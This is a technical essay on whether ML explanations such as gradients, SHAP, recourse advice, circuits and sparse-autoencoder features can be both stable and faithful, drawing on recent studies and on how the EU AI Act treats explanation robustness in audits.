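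In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model has robust explanations with no loss of faithfulness. For other models, smoothing always makes the explanation more robust, but it can also make it less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support their theory with tests of six explanation methods on four kinds of network.

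Lin and colleagues' theorem shows that a Lipschitz model is enough to make removal-based explanations stable. Gradient explanations can be unstable even when the model is Lipschitz. The lender's rule is an example, because its gradient jumps even though its rating never changes faster than the input.

Experiments also show that training a model to classify robustly doesn't always make its explanations robust. It did on ImageNet, where Wang and colleagues found that attacks changed the explanation maps of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only a third as much as those of a standard one (0.31 against 0.93). But in 2024, Chen and colleagues trained models to classify correctly on inputs altered to disturb the explanation, and the explanations became more stable on three of eight datasets and less stable on four. On the income data, the share of top features that survived an attack fell from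 87.6 to 68.4 percent. They used a fast form of adversarial training, and a more thorough one might have done better. Still, a provider can't assume that robust predictions come with robust explanations, so an auditor has to test the explanations separately.

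## When the model itself is unstable

Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that gives the same list of numbers for every input, whatever the model does, has the lowest possible maximum sensitivity. It would be the best explanation if stability were the only requirement, yet it contains no information about the model. Their harder objection to making explanations more stable is that the model itself may be sensitive to its input, and an explanation that changes less than the model does may then be false.

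To catch empty explanations, they pair sensitivity with a measure of faithfulness that they call infidelity:

infidelity = average of (E(x) · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here f is the model's score and I is a change that the evaluator subtracts from the input. The product E(x) · I is the fall in the score that the attribution predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. An attribution of zero for every feature predicts no change, so its infidelity is the average squared change in the score. But for a linear model, using the model's weights as the attribution for every input predicts every change exactly, so the infidelity is zero. Giving every input the same explanation is therefore a fault only when the same change affects the score differently at different inputs.

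### How much a faithful explanation has to change

Sengupta and colleagues exclude empty explanations with a condition that they call local faithfulness. For all x′ near x, and for some fixed positive number c,

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≥ c · |f(x) − f(x′)|

Dividing both sides by ‖x − x′‖ and taking the largest ratio gives a lower bound on the explanation's Lipschitz constant:

L(E) ≥ c · L(f)

Suppose c is 0.5, and raising an applicant's income by 10 euros changes the score by 0.2. With income measured in thousands of euros, the ratio of score change to income change is 0.2/0.01 = 20, so a faithful explanation's constant is at least 0.5 × 20 = 10. If an audit rule limited the constant to 5, only an unfaithful explanation could pass.

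If a model's output jumps, there can be no finite limit on how sensitive a locally faithful explanation is to input changes. Sengupta and colleagues prove that if arbitrarily small input changes can move the output by at least some amount η, such an explanation must jump by at least c · η. This applies to a decision tree that splits applicants at an income of 30,000 euros, and to any yes-or-no decision based on a score cutoff. The theorem does not cover the scores of ReLU networks, which are continuous, so a provider can sometimes avoid it by explaining the score instead of the decision. Sengupta and colleagues add that their result does not rule out stability in general, and they suggest smoothing the model or testing stability only away from the jumps.

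Their condition is too strict for some explanations. The weights of a linear model stay the same while the score changes, so they fail it for every positive c, although they describe the model perfectly. The condition suits explanations that account for the size of the score instead of its slope. SHAP values, for example, add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. If the reference is fixed and there are d features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

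|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ √d · ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖

so c is 1/√d. Together with Lin and colleagues' upper limit, this means that for a loan model with ten features, SHAP's Lipschitz constant must lie between 0.32 and 6.3 times the model's. For the lender's rule, max(x₁, x₂), the lower limit is 0.71, and the largest ratio for applicants with non-negative numbers is about 1.14. A demand for SHAP values more stable than the lower limit allows is a demand for a different model.

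The main doubt about stability is that a model may reach the same output in different ways. The lower bound does not settle this doubt, because it requires nothing of the explanation when the output stays the same. An auditor who can read the model's activations could use them in place of the output, and the same derivation would apply.

Sengupta and colleagues also prove that explanations are stable if the model is, assuming that the explanation depends on the input only through the model's output. Gradients and SHAP values don't meet that assumption under the lender's rule. The applicants with (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) have the same rating, but their gradients differ completely and their SHAP values differ slightly.

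### Advice that cannot be both useful and stable

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change, and researchers call the ability to reverse a decision recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an explanation recourse sensitive if it points towards an approved input whenever the person can reach one. The definition restricts only the explanation's direction, and only when an approved input is within reach. They prove that however far people can change their inputs, there is a continuous model for which no explanation is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Every Lipschitz explanation is continuous, so no Lipschitz explanation is recourse sensitive for such a model.

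One of their examples is an automatic check of identity photographs. Let x be the brightness of the person minus the brightness of the background. The model computes the contrast f(x) = x² and accepts the photograph if f(x) is at least 1. Suppose people can change x by at most 1.2.

At x = −0.5, the person is slightly darker than the background. Darkening the person by 0.5 reaches −1, but lightening would have to reach 1, which is 1.5 away and too far. The advice must therefore be to darken, which is a negative number. At x = 0.5, it must be to lighten, which is a positive number. Continuous advice that is negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5 must be zero somewhere in between. It can't be zero below −0.2, where only darkening works, or above 0.2, where only lightening works. So it is zero for some photograph between −0.2 and 0.2, whose owner could have succeeded by either darkening or lightening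 the person.

SmoothGrad gives 2x for this model, which is stable but equals zero when the person and the background are equally bright. Fokkema and colleagues ran several attribution methods on a photograph of this kind. The gradient methods and one version of LIME scored every pixel zero. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, and another version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score. None of these maps would have helped, because lightening or darkening the whole picture evenly does not change the contrast.

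SmoothGrad's direction is wrong for only one value of x, and the theorem guarantees only one such failure. But an explanation that avoids this failure has to jump, which affects everyone near the jump. At x = 0.01 the nearest acceptable photograph has a lighter person, and at x = −0.01 a darker one. The advice changes from 0.99 to −0.99 while x changes by 0.02, a ratio of 99. Fokkema and colleagues warn that in extreme cases every person could be close to such a jump.

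For this model, the conflict arises only when people can change x by at least 1 but less than 2. If they can change x by only 0.9, nobody between −0.1 and 0.1 can get a photograph accepted, so the advice can pass through zero there without misleading anyone, and 2x is correct for everyone else. If they can change x by 2, lightening the person works for every refused photograph, so everyone can get the same advice.

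Some models avoid the conflict. Fokkema and colleagues prove that pointing to the nearest approved input is both continuous and recourse sensitive if the set of approved inputs is convex. A set is convex if every point on a straight line between two of its members also belongs to it. By a standard property of convex sets, this advice never changes faster than the input. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose rating is at most 0.5. The approved applicants are those with both numbers at or below 0.5, and they form a convex set. The applicant with (1.00, 0.99) should lower the numbers by 0.50 and 0.49, and the one with (0.99, 1.00) by 0.49 and 0.50. The advice changes exactly as much as the input, a ratio of 1, compared with 100 for the gradients of the same model. However, few models used in practice are this simple, and Fokkema and colleagues consider a restriction to such models unworkable.

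Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving people a set of options instead of a single direction. For the photographs, the set contains only "darker" below −0.2, both options from −0.2 to 0.2, and only "lighter" above 0.2. An option still appears or disappears at each boundary, so the set is not stable in every sense. But any two refused photographs less than 0.4 apart share at least one option, and nobody loses a workable option. If the provider drops the limit on reach and states both targets, −1 and 1, the set is the same for every refused photograph. With many features, a complete set could be too long to read, and Fokkema and colleagues present the idea only as preliminary.

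The theorem is about advice, but an auditor often wants a reason. At both −0.5 and 0.5, the check refuses the photograph because its contrast is 0.25 and the check requires 1. That reason is true and stable, although the advice that follows from it at one point is the opposite of the advice at the other. Fokkema and colleagues' results therefore matter most for audits of refusal notices and counterfactual explanations, and less for audits of which features a model relies on.

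### Measuring the explanation against the model

If an explanation has to change when the model does, an auditor can compare the two changes. Relative stability does this, but it sets only an upper limit. A constant explanation has a change of zero and still gets the best possible score. A test that also excludes empty explanations needs a limit on each side:

c · D ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ C · D

where D is the change in the model. The left-hand side is Sengupta and colleagues' condition with the model's output or activations as the yardstick, and the right-hand side is a form of relative stability.

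Wiegreffe and colleagues devised a test for both kinds of mismatch in models that write an explanation along with each label (described in Ambsdorf 2022, *Benchmarking Faithfulness*). They add random noise to the model's inputs at increasing strengths. At each strength, they record how many labels change, how accurate the labels are, and how much the explanations help a second model predict the right label. They argue that if the explanation depends on the same computation as the label, both should become unstable at the same noise levels. If the labels get much worse while the explanations remain as good as before, the explanations probably do not describe how the model chose the labels.

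Passing the test proves little, because two separate computations on the same noisy input may fail at the same noise level. Wiegreffe and colleagues present passing only as a necessary condition for faithfulness. Even that is doubtful if the reasons behind a model's label can change while the label stays the same, because a faithful explanation would then become unstable before the label does. Saliency maps would often fail a version of this test. When Repetto and colleagues applied JPEG compression to chest X-rays, few labels changed but the plain gradient maps changed greatly, even though the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each input. A mismatch is therefore a reason to examine the explanation further, but is not enough to reject it.

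A companion test by the same researchers removes input features instead of adding noise. They remove the features that matter most for the explanation, retrain the model, and check whether its labels get worse. They also run the test in reverse, removing the features that matter most for the label and checking whether the explanations get worse. This checks whether the label and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input, which the noise test does not check.

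### Stating the scale of the explanation

Much of the conflict between stability and faithfulness disappears once the provider states how large a change the explanation should cover. Yeh and colleagues prove that which attribution method has the lowest infidelity depends on the choice of the perturbation I. If I changes one feature by a vanishingly small amount, the best explanation is the gradient. If I removes groups of features with the weighting that SHAP uses, multiplying the best explanation by the input gives the SHAP values.

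The table applies their measure to the two applicants under the lender's rule. For each set of changes, it gives the attribution with the lowest infidelity, the ratio of the change in that attribution to the change in the input, and its remaining infidelity.

| Changes tried | Applicant (1.00, 0.99) | Applicant (0.99, 1.00) | Ratio | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number falls by less than 0.01 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 | 0 |
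| One number falls by 0.5 | (0.02, 0) | (0, 0.02) | 2 | 0 |
| One number or both fall by 0.5 | (0.35, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.35) | 2 | 0.027 |

The explanations in the first two rows are perfectly faithful to the changes they cover, but the first is 50 times less stable. For very small changes, only the larger number matters. For a change of 0.5, lowering either number alone hardly lowers the rating, because the other keeps it high. In the third row, both numbers matter about equally. But no list of two numbers predicts all three changes correctly, and the typical error is 0.16.

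The second row is an instance of a general rule. If the evaluator lowers one feature at a time by r, the most faithful score for feature i is the resulting fall in the model's output divided by r. When the model has a Lipschitz constant K, the fall changes at most 2K times as fast as the input. For d features, this gives

L(E) ≤ 2√d · K / r

For the lender's rule with r = 0.5, the limit is about 5.7. So every Lipschitz model has an explanation that is both stable and exactly faithful to changes of a stated size. The limit grows as r shrinks, and it excludes nothing for gradients, which correspond to r near zero. An audit rule that limits the Lipschitz constant without stating r lets the provider choose a large r and submit an explanation of larger changes, for which stability is easier to achieve.

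The size of the change is only one of several choices that decide whether an explanation counts as faithful. Shanklin and colleagues break down a broad class of faithfulness tests into the comparisons each test makes, its rule for judging each comparison, and how it combines the results. They prove that infidelity, too, can conflict with the sufficiency test and with the comprehensiveness test. In their view, such conflicts arise because the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open. They apply this analysis to a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing the reasons in its refusal notices, and find that the setting supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open.

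Whether stability conflicts with faithfulness therefore depends on the size of the input change. For the lender's rule, they conflict when changes are tiny but not when changes are 0.5. For a refusal notice, the relevant changes are probably those an applicant could make within some months. For an audit of manipulation, they may be the very small changes that an attacker makes.

### The argument that stability supports faithfulness

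In their May 2026 position paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues take the opposite view of the relationship, arguing that robust interpretations should help researchers find the faithful ones. In their example, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires a gender, and one neuron determines that it chooses the masculine form. In their simplified training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. If the neuron responds to "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which would be a bias, but if it responds to "male", its activity is no evidence of bias. A sentence about a male teacher would distinguish the two labels, because only "male" predicts that the neuron will be active.

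This is a good argument for testing labels on varied inputs, since a label that fits by coincidence is unlikely to keep fitting, but it doesn't show that explanations should stay the same. The neuron's activation has to change when the gender changes, and only the link between the activation and the label should be constant. Lee and colleagues want the distance between two explanations to be proportional to the difference in meaning between the cases, which rules out constant explanations as well as erratic ones.

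A theorem by Yeh and colleagues puts the argument in a stronger form. Let A be the largest change, among neighbours of x, in the effect that the explanation predicts for I. Let B be the largest change in the model's score among those neighbours, and B′ the same quantity around x − I. If A is larger than B + B′, then x or one of its neighbours has an infidelity of at least

((A − B − B′) / 2)²

The theorem means that an explanation much less stable than the model must be wrong for some nearby input. For example, if the explanation is the gradient of the lender's rule and I lowers debt by 0.5, the gradient predicts that the rating will fall by 0.5 for the first applicant and not at all for the second, so A is 0.5. If neighbours differ by at most 0.01 in each number, B and B′ are at most 0.01. The prediction must then be off by at least 0.24 for someone in the neighbourhood. It is off by 0.49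 for the first applicant, whose rating would fall by only 0.01. If I lowers debt by 0.001 instead, A is too small for the theorem to apply, and the gradient's prediction is exactly right for both applicants.

Instability can therefore expose an unfaithful explanation, provided that the auditor measures it relative to the model's behavior and at a stated scale. But stability doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Anders and colleagues' altered loan model has a perfectly stable gradient that hides the role of gender. Lee and colleagues also call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, because both readings of the neuron can be reproducible, and only testing their predictions on new kinds of cases can distinguish them. None of the four families of methods they rate fully meets their standards, and they mark sparse autoencoders as failing on reproducibility.

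Some experimental evidence links the two properties. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary network for handwritten digits with one trained to resist deliberate changes to its input. For SHAP, maximum sensitivity fell from 0.35 to 0.23 and infidelity from 1.20 to 0.14. Both measures also improved for the seven other explanations they tested. The size of the gain for gradient explanations is uncertain, because some of the sensitivities reported for the ordinary network are above 2, which is impossible if each explanation has a length of 1, as the description of the experiment states. Infidelity also falls when a model's score changes less, even if the explanation's error is no smaller relative to that change. Because the experiment compares two models, it shows that a provider may be able to build a model that is easier to explain, but it gives no reason to prefer the more stable of two explanations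 of the same model.

Smoothing leaves the model unchanged, and its benefit is limited. As Yeh and colleagues averaged the gradient over increasingly wide neighbourhoods, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

### When the instability is the finding

Suppose two refused applicants differ only in income: one earns 30,000 euros and the other 29,990. The explanation attributes the first refusal mainly to debt and the second mainly to the postcode. The auditor should first repeat each explanation on the same input to check that random sampling did not cause the difference, and then change the postcode in both files. If the first score stays the same and the second moves by 0.3, both explanations are right, and the model uses the postcode for one applicant but not for an almost identical one. The auditor should report that as a fault in the model. A smoother explanation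 would have given the postcode some weight for both applicants and hidden the difference. If the two scores move by the same amount, at least one explanation is wrong, and the finding concerns the explanation method.

A real change of reasons is not always a fault. Under the lender's rule, the gradient switches from debt to late payments because the two are almost tied, so an auditor can report them as joint reasons. If a bank has a documented rule that applies only above a certain loan amount, the reasons should change at that amount. For data that change over time, such as electricity demand, Sengupta and colleagues similarly expect explanations to vary smoothly while conditions are stable and to change abruptly only when the underlying system does. The auditor therefore has to ask whether the provider can give a reason for the switch that does not depend on how training happened to turn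 out.

Yeh and colleagues describe a toy model in which the switching is hard to justify. With the first input at 20, the output stays at 16 while the second input rises from 11 to 12. It then climbs to 17 as the second input rises to 13, stays there until 14, and so on. The gradient gives the second input no importance at 11.9 and all the importance at 12.1. They regard the smoothed explanation, (0.5, 0.5), as more faithful, because raising the second input from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. That is true for large changes, but if this were a credit score, someone at 11.1 who improved by 0.8 would gain nothing, while someone at 12.1 with the same improvement would gain 0.8. The smoothed explanation hides this difference, which the unstable gradient shows. The switches are also common, since every value of the second input in this range is within 0.5 of one.

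When a model's output changes sharply between similar inputs, a stable explanation is a reason for suspicion. An auditor can measure how fast the score changes by querying the model, before looking at any explanation. If a difference of 10 euros between two applicants moves the score by 0.2 but the SHAP values barely change, the values can't add up correctly for both. Either the provider calculated them incorrectly, or they describe a smoother model than the one that made the decisions.

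## Instability that input tests do not reveal

A stability test changes the input and keeps everything else the same, including the random seed and the settings of the explanation method. An explanation can pass this test and still depend heavily on those choices. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a German credit dataset. A model rejects a loan application with high confidence, and SHAP gives the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main reasons. A second run on the same model and applicant gives savings, checking account status and credit history instead.

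SHAP replaces the features it removes with values from a sample of people, and it drew a new sample of 100 for each run. A provider that fixes the random seed gets the same sample every time, so an explanation could pass an input test even if another seed would give different reasons. On larger datasets, rerunning SHAP generally changed the explanation more than retraining the model did, while on smaller ones retraining usually changed it more. Replacing the random sample with a summary of typical groups made repeated runs agree more, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full training data.

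### 15,840 ways to look for one circuit

The Lipschitz condition does not apply to circuits derived from a whole set of prompts, but these circuits depend on the analyst's choices. In August 2026, Mahale reported how much these choices matter for GPT-2 small on a standard task, in which the model should predict "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to".

To find the circuit, an analyst runs the model on many such prompts and on altered versions without the clue. A discovery method scores each of the model's 32,491 connections by how much the output depends on it. The analyst keeps the connections with the highest scores, using a metric and a threshold to decide how many. Mahale took several options for each step from published software, fixed the analysis plan in advance, and tried 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. For the other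 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short claim about whether early, middle or late layers dominate and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. A provider might file this kind of claim under the EU's AI Act.

If n_c combinations give claim c, and N is the total number of combinations, the share of pairs that give different claims is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

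F, which Mahale calls the flip rate, was 73.2 percent. With nine different claims, it could not have been much above 89 percent. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1 percent of the combinations. The next, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5 percent. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections.

Part of this contradiction comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same claim, which must be the most common one, because the only other claim with enough cases describes sparse circuits. But these circuits contain almost a third of the model's connections, so they do little to locate the behaviour. Another 2,492 circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small gave the right answer about half the time. An auditor could reasonably reject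 both kinds before comparing claims.

Discovered circuits of equal size had a flip rate of 27.5 percent, compared with 42.3 percent for random circuits of the same sizes, so discovery methods do find real information about the model. The advantage comes from circuits with at most 200 connections, where the flip rate was 34 to 58 percent for discovered circuits and 64 to 73 percent for random ones. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections include every component and always lead to the same claim, so they are not a useful comparison at that size.

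### The filability criterion

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is reliable enough to file. Let π* be the share of defensible combinations that give the most common claim. The claim is filable at a tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α

To meet a tolerance of 5, 10 or 20 percent, the most common claim would need a share of 95, 90 or 80 percent respectively, but its share was 41.1 percent. In the simplest version, a choice between two claims meant for a person affected by a decision, its share was 72.9 percent, still below the lowest of these thresholds.

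The rule spares a regulator from deciding which settings are correct. The provider lists the defensible settings with a published source for each, publishes the program that turns circuits into claims, and reports the share. But a provider could pass by leaving out settings that give a different answer, or by making a claim as vague as "the model uses some of its components", which would score 100 percent but give the auditor no useful information.

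A claim can also pass even when analysts would often disagree. If 80 percent of combinations give the same claim, two analysts who each choose a combination at random would file different claims 32 to 36 percent of the time. Both would get the majority claim 64 percent of the time, and both would get the same minority claim at most 4 percent of the time. At the strictest tolerance, they would disagree about 10 percent of the time.

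### Choices about inputs and choices about method

Mahale also calculated how often two analysts would disagree if they agreed on one choice and varied all the others.

| Choice that both analysts share | Flip rate | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | – |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 59.4% | 13.77 |
| What replaces a removed connection | 70.1% | 3.02 |
| How to score connections | 70.2% | 2.98 |
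| Threshold | 70.7% | 2.46 |
| How to alter the prompts | 70.9% | 2.24 |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% | 0.84 |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% | 0.09 |

In this study, agreeing on the wording or the sample of prompts hardly helped, so an audit that tested only for variation in the inputs would have missed most of the disagreement. Agreeing on the metric helped more than all the other choices in the table combined, but even then the analysts would disagree more than half the time.

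These figures do not show how much one analyst's claim would change if only the prompts changed. Suppose there are two samples of prompts and two metrics. The first metric gives "early" on sample A and "late" on sample B, and the second metric gives the reverse. Two analysts who each pick a sample and a metric at random will disagree half the time, and the rate is the same if they share a sample and pick only the metric at random. Yet if one analyst keeps the same metric and switches samples, the claim always reverses.

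Mahale tried only two wordings, but other evidence suggests that wording can matter a great deal. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs when it was used to intervene on another. Circuits also depended on the template in the task that Mahale used.

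Mahale's results also cover only one model and one task. A replication on the model Pythia-160M was planned but had not yet been run. The threshold discarded just over half of the combinations, including 78 percent of those judged by sufficiency but only 0.3 percent of those judged by comprehensiveness. The flip rate therefore depends partly on which combinations remained.

### Whether different circuits do the same work

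Two circuits can share few connections and still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the text, varying how common the words were. Even when the words were equally common, two circuits from repeated extractions shared only 39 to 80 percent of the connections found in either, depending on the model.

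Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one kind of word, such as rare words. Adding them to the connections that all the circuits shared improved performance on other words 81 to 97 percent as much as on the words they came from. Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery methods pick one of many interchangeable circuits. If they are right, low overlap between circuits is not evidence that the model computes the answer in different ways. A claim that one particular set of connections is responsible could still mislead an auditor.

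Mahale replies that the circuits in the GPT-2 study were not interchangeable. Two circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right in 60.3 percent of cases, compared with about 59.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. This is good evidence that circuits with many errors behave differently. For circuits that are right 95 percent of the time, however, kappa depends on whether their few errors coincide, and is little help in judging how they reach the right answers. The two studies also varied different things, since Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method and its settings fixed for each model. Circuits found by one method may therefore be interchangeable even if those found by different methods are not.

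The choice of test can matter as much as the method used to find a circuit. Some tests keep only the connections in the circuit, while others keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one outgoing connection in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that the second kind could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An accuracy figure in an audit file therefore means little unless the file also records which connections the test kept.

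### A circuit as a statistical estimate

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) compares circuit discovery to estimating an average from a sample. The importance of a connection varies from prompt to prompt. The analyst wants to know its average importance over all prompts of a certain kind, but has only the prompts in the dataset.

For GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often close to half its average. With 100 prompts, the average would be uncertain by about 0.5/√100, or 5 percent. A faster method that estimates the scores from gradients often had a standard deviation larger than the average, so it would need more than 400 prompts for the same precision. If the averages of two connections near the cutoff differ by less than this uncertainty, a new sample of prompts can easily swap them,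 much as a small input change swaps nearly tied features in a TopK dictionary.

Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times, allowing prompts to repeat, and ran the discovery method on each new version. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits overlapped by 56 percent on average. The overlap was 79 percent with newly generated prompts and 80 percent with paraphrases, though the paraphrase figure leaves out one task. In the worst cases, changing the method's settings reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to between 7 and 9 percent. Some of these circuits were tiny, which exaggerates the differences. Replacing one connection in a circuit of seven reduces the overlap to 75 percent.

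They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80 percent across at least 100 resampled datasets. An auditor could run this test without knowing the correct circuit. But the test would not detect a badly chosen metric, because every run would use the same one.

Better methods can reduce the variation between samples. Wu and colleagues' own scoring method gave overlaps at least as high as the standard method's. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method, tested on image classifiers, that includes a component only if it is selected often enough across many random subsets of the data, and abstains on borderline cases. The resulting circuits were highly stable across 40 random seeds.

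A circuit's faithfulness score can also vary sharply between prompts for a reason that has little to do with the circuit. Wu and colleagues use

unfaithfulness = |1 − Q′/Q|

where Q is how much the model's output changes between a prompt and its altered version, and Q′ is the same change when only the circuit responds to the prompt. Zero is the best score. If Q is 0.01 and Q′ is 0.21, the score is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. They found scores this high in practice, mostly for prompts where Q was close to zero. An auditor should look at the difference between Q′ and Q before concluding that a circuit has failed.

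### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Training a dictionary starts from random weights, and a different start can produce different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the starting weights. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. A feature was recurring if it had a match in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and one-off if it had a match in at most 5 percent. The table also includes other types of dictionary they trained.

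| Selection rule | Active features | Recurring | One-off | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 90.2% |

ReLU does best here, as it does under small input changes, but it reconstructs the activations less accurately. With TopK, allowing more active features improves the reconstruction, but fewer features recur.

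In an audit, one dictionary may therefore have a "security bypass" feature while another, trained on the same data, has no match for it. Two auditors using different dictionaries could then reach different findings about the same transcript, even if both dictionaries gave stable readings when the transcript was paraphrased.

One-off features differ between dictionaries, but together they cover nearly the same subspace, or set of directions in the model's activations, so they are not simply noise. Two maps can similarly cover the same ground with grids turned at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 80 features had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. An auditor may therefore be able to trust that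 the model uses a certain subspace, but not the particular features one dictionary finds there or their labels.

Many one-off features respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Removing one-off features had little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's predictions, which is reassuring for typical text. But they are active less than half as often as recurring features, and a small average effect is weak evidence about rare cases.

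Comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds can also show that a dictionary has learned nothing about the trained model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred across seeds. The features' labels could still score well, which Heap and colleagues had also found.

More training data makes features more likely to recur across seeds, up to a point. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M from three seeds. Leaving out features that matched in only one of the other two dictionaries, the share that matched in both rose from 15 percent after 50 million tokens to 76 percent after a billion. Counting all features, 64 percent matched in both after a billion tokens when 64 features were active at a time, but only 3.4 percent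 did when 256 were active. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of one-off features levelled off at about 8 percent, even after ten billion tokens. Both studies gave every dictionary the data in the same order, which probably makes the features more alike than they would be in independent training runs.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data, using a stricter rule that requires both the encoder and decoder directions to match. For Gemma 2 2B with a variant of TopK, only 2.2 percent of the features learned from 5 million tokens matched those learned from 500 million. With 50 million tokens, the share was 28.9 percent. The dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well as the one trained on the most, so good reconstruction is weak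 evidence that another training run would find the same features.

Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, and an auditor may have access to only one. Lim and colleagues found that they could often use six statistics of a single dictionary to predict which features would recur. Their classifier ranked a recurring feature above a non-recurring one 87 percent of the time. The best single predictor was how similar a feature's direction was to those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary, with more similar features recurring more often. Training the classifier still requires several dictionaries, but one trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it was right 77 percent of the time after an adjustment for scale, but did worse than chance without the adjustment.

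## What an audit could require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but it does not require their explanations to be stable. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires providers, where appropriate, to guard against adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make the model err. If altering a photograph changes its saliency map but not the label the model assigns, the model has not made such an error.

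Article 15 also requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. If a provider builds an explanation tool into the system, a lawyer might argue that its explanations count as outputs. The rule would still not stop the provider from manipulating those explanations, because it covers only third parties. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the article even when it is applied to AI systems themselves.

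The Act's provisions on explanations set no measure of stability. Under Article 13 in the Commission's edition, a deployer, such as a bank that uses a credit model, must be able to interpret the system's output. The instructions for use must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. This is probably the closest the Act comes to a stability requirement, because an overseer who sees different reasons for two nearly identical applicants may not know whether the model or the explanation tool caused the difference.

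Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of those decisions. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decisions. If earning ten euros more would have changed the main reason given to an applicant, that reason is a poor basis for a challenge, but Article 86 does not exclude it.

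Articles 13 to 15 do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026 to amend the Act, gave providers longer to comply but left the wording of these articles unchanged. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under its Annex I. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the Annex III uses. Article 86 applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk also start later, so it is unclear how much Article 86 covers in the meantime.

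A provider could voluntarily report stability under the existing text. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the metrics used to test compliance, signed and dated test reports, and an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. A stability score for the explanation tool would fit there. The 2026 amendment lets smaller companies use a simplified form, so a duty to report stability would apply to them only if the form included it. The amendment also directs the Commission to request further technical standards for high-risk systems, and these could include a stability test without a change in the law.

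AI companies' own assessments, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes go further than the Act by using evidence from inside the model. But none of the provisions above requires a company that cites a dictionary feature to report how often that feature stays active when the input is paraphrased.

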